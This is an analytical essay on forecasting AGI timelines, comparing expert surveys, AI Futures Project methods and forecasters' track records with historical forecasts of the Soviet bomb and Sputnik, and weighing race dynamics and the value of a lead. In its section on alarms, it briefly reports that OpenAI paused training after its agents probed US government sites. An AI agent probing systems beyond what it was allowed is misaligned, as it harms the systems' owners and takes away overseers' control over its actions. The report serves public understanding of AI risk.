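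Soddy warned about the energy in radium without knowing when people would be able to release it. The human brain plays the part of radium in the argument for AGI, because it is a physical object that already does intellectual work. Although some sceptics doubt that anything non-biological can be intelligent, the brain is good evidence that AGI is possible, but it doesn't help us predict when AGI will arrive.

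Fisher and Severini argue that experts disagree about AGI mainly because they hold different views of history and technological change, rather than of the technology itself. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has said that optimists and pessimists differ mostly in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini's argument seems right about forecasts of AI's effects on society over a century. It is less convincing about forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, because forecasters can soon check those.

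Forecasts of AI's impact vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that AI experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rival the rise of human beings. In Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. People who agree about when AGI will arrive can therefore still make very different forecasts of its strategic impact.

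### What the dates refer to

In April and May 2026, the Institute asked its panel about a demanding version of AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

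Reporting this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the condition. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which happens in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two different questions.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much earlier dates for a different milestone. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, who had argued with Aird about surprising advances, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

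| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile | Median of 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2047 | The same |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 | Unclear |
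| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2030 | Unclear |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | This is a target, not a probability |

OpenAI, a leading AI company, stated its target in *Research acceleration* (2026). Companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets even when they expect to miss them, but the target does show which route OpenAI has in mind. Like the AI Futures Project, OpenAI expects AI to take over much of the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project lists several things that might slow this down, including a shortage of data and AI whose judgement or reliability improves more slowly than its technical skill.

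The AI Futures Project added the condition about technical feasibility in August 2026, after admitting that it had never been clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. The new forecasts resemble RAND's satellite forecast, which counted the time from a decision to build one. If government intervention delays the Automated Coder, the forecasts won't have been wrong.

### How the early dates are calculated

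Kokotajlo and Lifland had relied mainly on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. Lowering that requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of his revision.

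In August the group added a method that it prefers, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them U times as fast, the model assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently doubles their speed, that U − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. U − 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes

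log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

The forecast depends on how much AI speeds up work today, which is very uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Employees surveyed at Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported an average factor of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the forecast date to the spring of 2030, while starting from 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027, about two and a half years earlier.

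A third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for every method, and according to a footnote, they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as it was with the many forecasts of "five years" to a Soviet bomb.

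### How recent forecasts turned out

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). Late in 2025, for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of a set of very hard programming problems the best AI system would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

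One reader pointed out that the set contained only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, but earlier models had together already solved three of those five, so it added only two to the total. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, but the experts were still off by about four years on the question they had answered.

Something similar happened in the spring 2026 survey. The median expert expected the best AI to complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast implied that task length would double about every seven months. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

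The same bias appeared in an older tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed 38 questions that had resolved since 2022 and found that participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who had the best general records, underestimated it most.

People who follow AI closely have forecast benchmark results better, though not in every case. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for professional cybersecurity tasks (62% against an actual 82%) and too high for a test of fixing software faults (88% against an actual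 80.9%).

Their forecasts of AI's effects were worse. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Their median forecasts that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of three kinds of risk were 60%, 30% and 65%. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

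This record is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel's median, but we can't tell from it how much earlier. A system can do well on short problems with clearly marked answers and still be poor at a job in which nobody marks the answers. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness, since customers were paying far more than even enthusiasts had expected. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 also forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected them later, so we can't use a good one-year record to decide whose long-range date to trust.

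The way a survey counts answers can also mislead. In the panel's early work, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one question asked what percentage of panelists would eventually say a given scenario best matched events. A person could be certain that 60% would choose "slow progress" without thinking that slow progress had a 60% chance. The Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had handled this distinction.

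### Will anyone sound an alarm?

In 2017, when many people thought AGI too distant to worry about, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nothing would happen beforehand to make everyone agree it was close. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's interpretation was that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment.

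He expected many signs that AGI was near, but thought people would always be able to dispute them. Researchers at the frontier will always find their own work difficult, so they can't use that difficulty to judge how close they are. He also claimed that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He relied partly on the disputed stories about Wright and Fermi, but he had better evidence from AI itself. When he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, they fell silent, and only two eventually answered. In a survey of AI researchers, one group estimated that every occupation would be automated in 121 years, while another estimated that machines would do every task better and more cheaply in 44 years.

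The developers' employees have since come close to sounding an alarm. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the number of signatories at about 1,337 and describes the letter as a request for American help in pacing AI progress. thezvi used the subtitle "Hearing the Fire Alarm" in *AI #179 Part 2*.

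By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers were asking governments and rivals to impose limits that no company felt able to adopt alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. That month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue*, 2026), although the Chinese statement called it simply an AI dialogue.

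These events count against part of Yudkowsky's claim. He defined an alarm as something that makes it socially acceptable to act, whether or not it proves there is a fire. A letter that more than a thousand insiders signed and their employers endorsed does make it easier for other insiders to speak. But it has not made such warnings acceptable to everyone. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, introduced the warning as "another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do.

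Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would remain open to dispute. OpenAI paused in response to agents behaving badly, which can happen whether AGI is two years away or thirty. The expert panel's median forecast was still 2050 that spring. Some of its members may have changed their minds since, but forecasters still disagree, so the letter and the pauses have not settled the question.

### How much would a lead be worth?

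In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. He estimated the size of the lead from past projects, including those to build nuclear bombs and reach space. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his finding that leading projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rival. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, and the Soviets had a satellite in orbit just under four months before the Americans.

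The margin in AI seems to be near the lower end of that range. The best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, according to an analysis cited by the AI Futures Project. The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. It is an advantage of about 1.5 to 1 if the leader's capability doubles every year, and 128 to 1 if it doubles every month. Bostrom was mainly concerned with very fast improvement, in which a rival could start its own surge only slightly later and still be hopelessly behind.

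In a reply written for Grace's discussion, AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a lead was unlikely. New technologies usually spread, because an inventor earns more by selling them widely than by keeping them private, and a small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would still be only about $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time.

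One reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world if it could overpower the armies that mattered. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that a rich company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's. He accepted that a sudden and unexpected jump in capability could change this.

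AI companies have grown since then, which weakens Christiano's arithmetic but not his main argument. A project with $30 billion, about the combined annualized revenue of the three companies in Epoch AI's survey, would have to grow 330-fold to reach the same $10 trillion. But these companies sell access to their models, as he expected, so much of the benefit goes to their customers.

The case for racing to build advanced AI depends on the answer to this question. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, makes sense only if one development would suddenly shift the balance of power, as nuclear weapons did. If military capability improved gradually, other states could keep up. To justify a race, superintelligence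 would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which already protects countries with weaker armies.

They then use this assumption to argue against the race. If China believed that an American project would end China's ability to deter an attack, it would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres before the project was finished. The Manhattan Project could avoid this by staying secret, but they doubt that anyone could hide an AI project of the size required. The argument is persuasive if both governments see the danger clearly, but governments that misjudge each other, as the Americans misjudged the Soviets over the missile gap, might race anyway.

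Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that proposes a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. A slower pace would make a lead of several months less valuable, and so reduce the reward for cheating.

### Sputnik moments

People also use Sputnik to describe events in AI, but they mean different things by it. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* traces the phrase to a 2011 interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He meant a demonstration impressive enough to convince the public and investors that AGI was feasible, which would then attract a lot of funding. As a narrower example, the entry gives the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov. Goertzel and a co-author thought that regulation after an AGI Sputnik moment would be futile or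 dangerous, and that people should therefore do safety research beforehand.

In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "AI's Sputnik moment". He meant that a rival had made progress, not that AGI had been proven feasible. The American company OpenAI had released a comparable reasoning model the previous autumn, so R1 was more like the Soviet atomic test of 1949, when a rival caught up sooner than most people expected. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, whereas the Soviets kept the rocket that launched Sputnik secret.

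R1 alarmed investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. But R1 doesn't seem to have started a race between states like the one that followed Sputnik. *AI 2027* had predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged this prediction wrong.

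### Better measured, worse defined

One objection to the comparison with nuclear weapons is that AI should be easier to foresee than the bomb was, because outsiders can test many of the models and track their scores from month to month. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could follow its progress in this way in 1944. As long as companies keep releasing their models, it is hard to imagine AI surprising most people as completely as Hiroshima did.

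But outsiders see only what companies choose to release. Anthropic was using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the preview on 7 April. That delay is short compared with those in wartime physics, but it would matter more if AI were improving much faster, and a company that feared theft or regulation might wait longer. Gordin compares this corporate secrecy with the military secrecy that misled forecasters of the Soviet bomb, though he thinks those forecasters had the easier task.

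AGI is also harder to define than a bomb. The Forecasting Research Institute's post defines it in two ways. The main text requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, but a footnote says it must exceed the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. AI could meet one definition years before the other. Radioactive debris was enough to prove that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The Institute has no equivalent evidence for AGI, so its question will resolve only when more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists.
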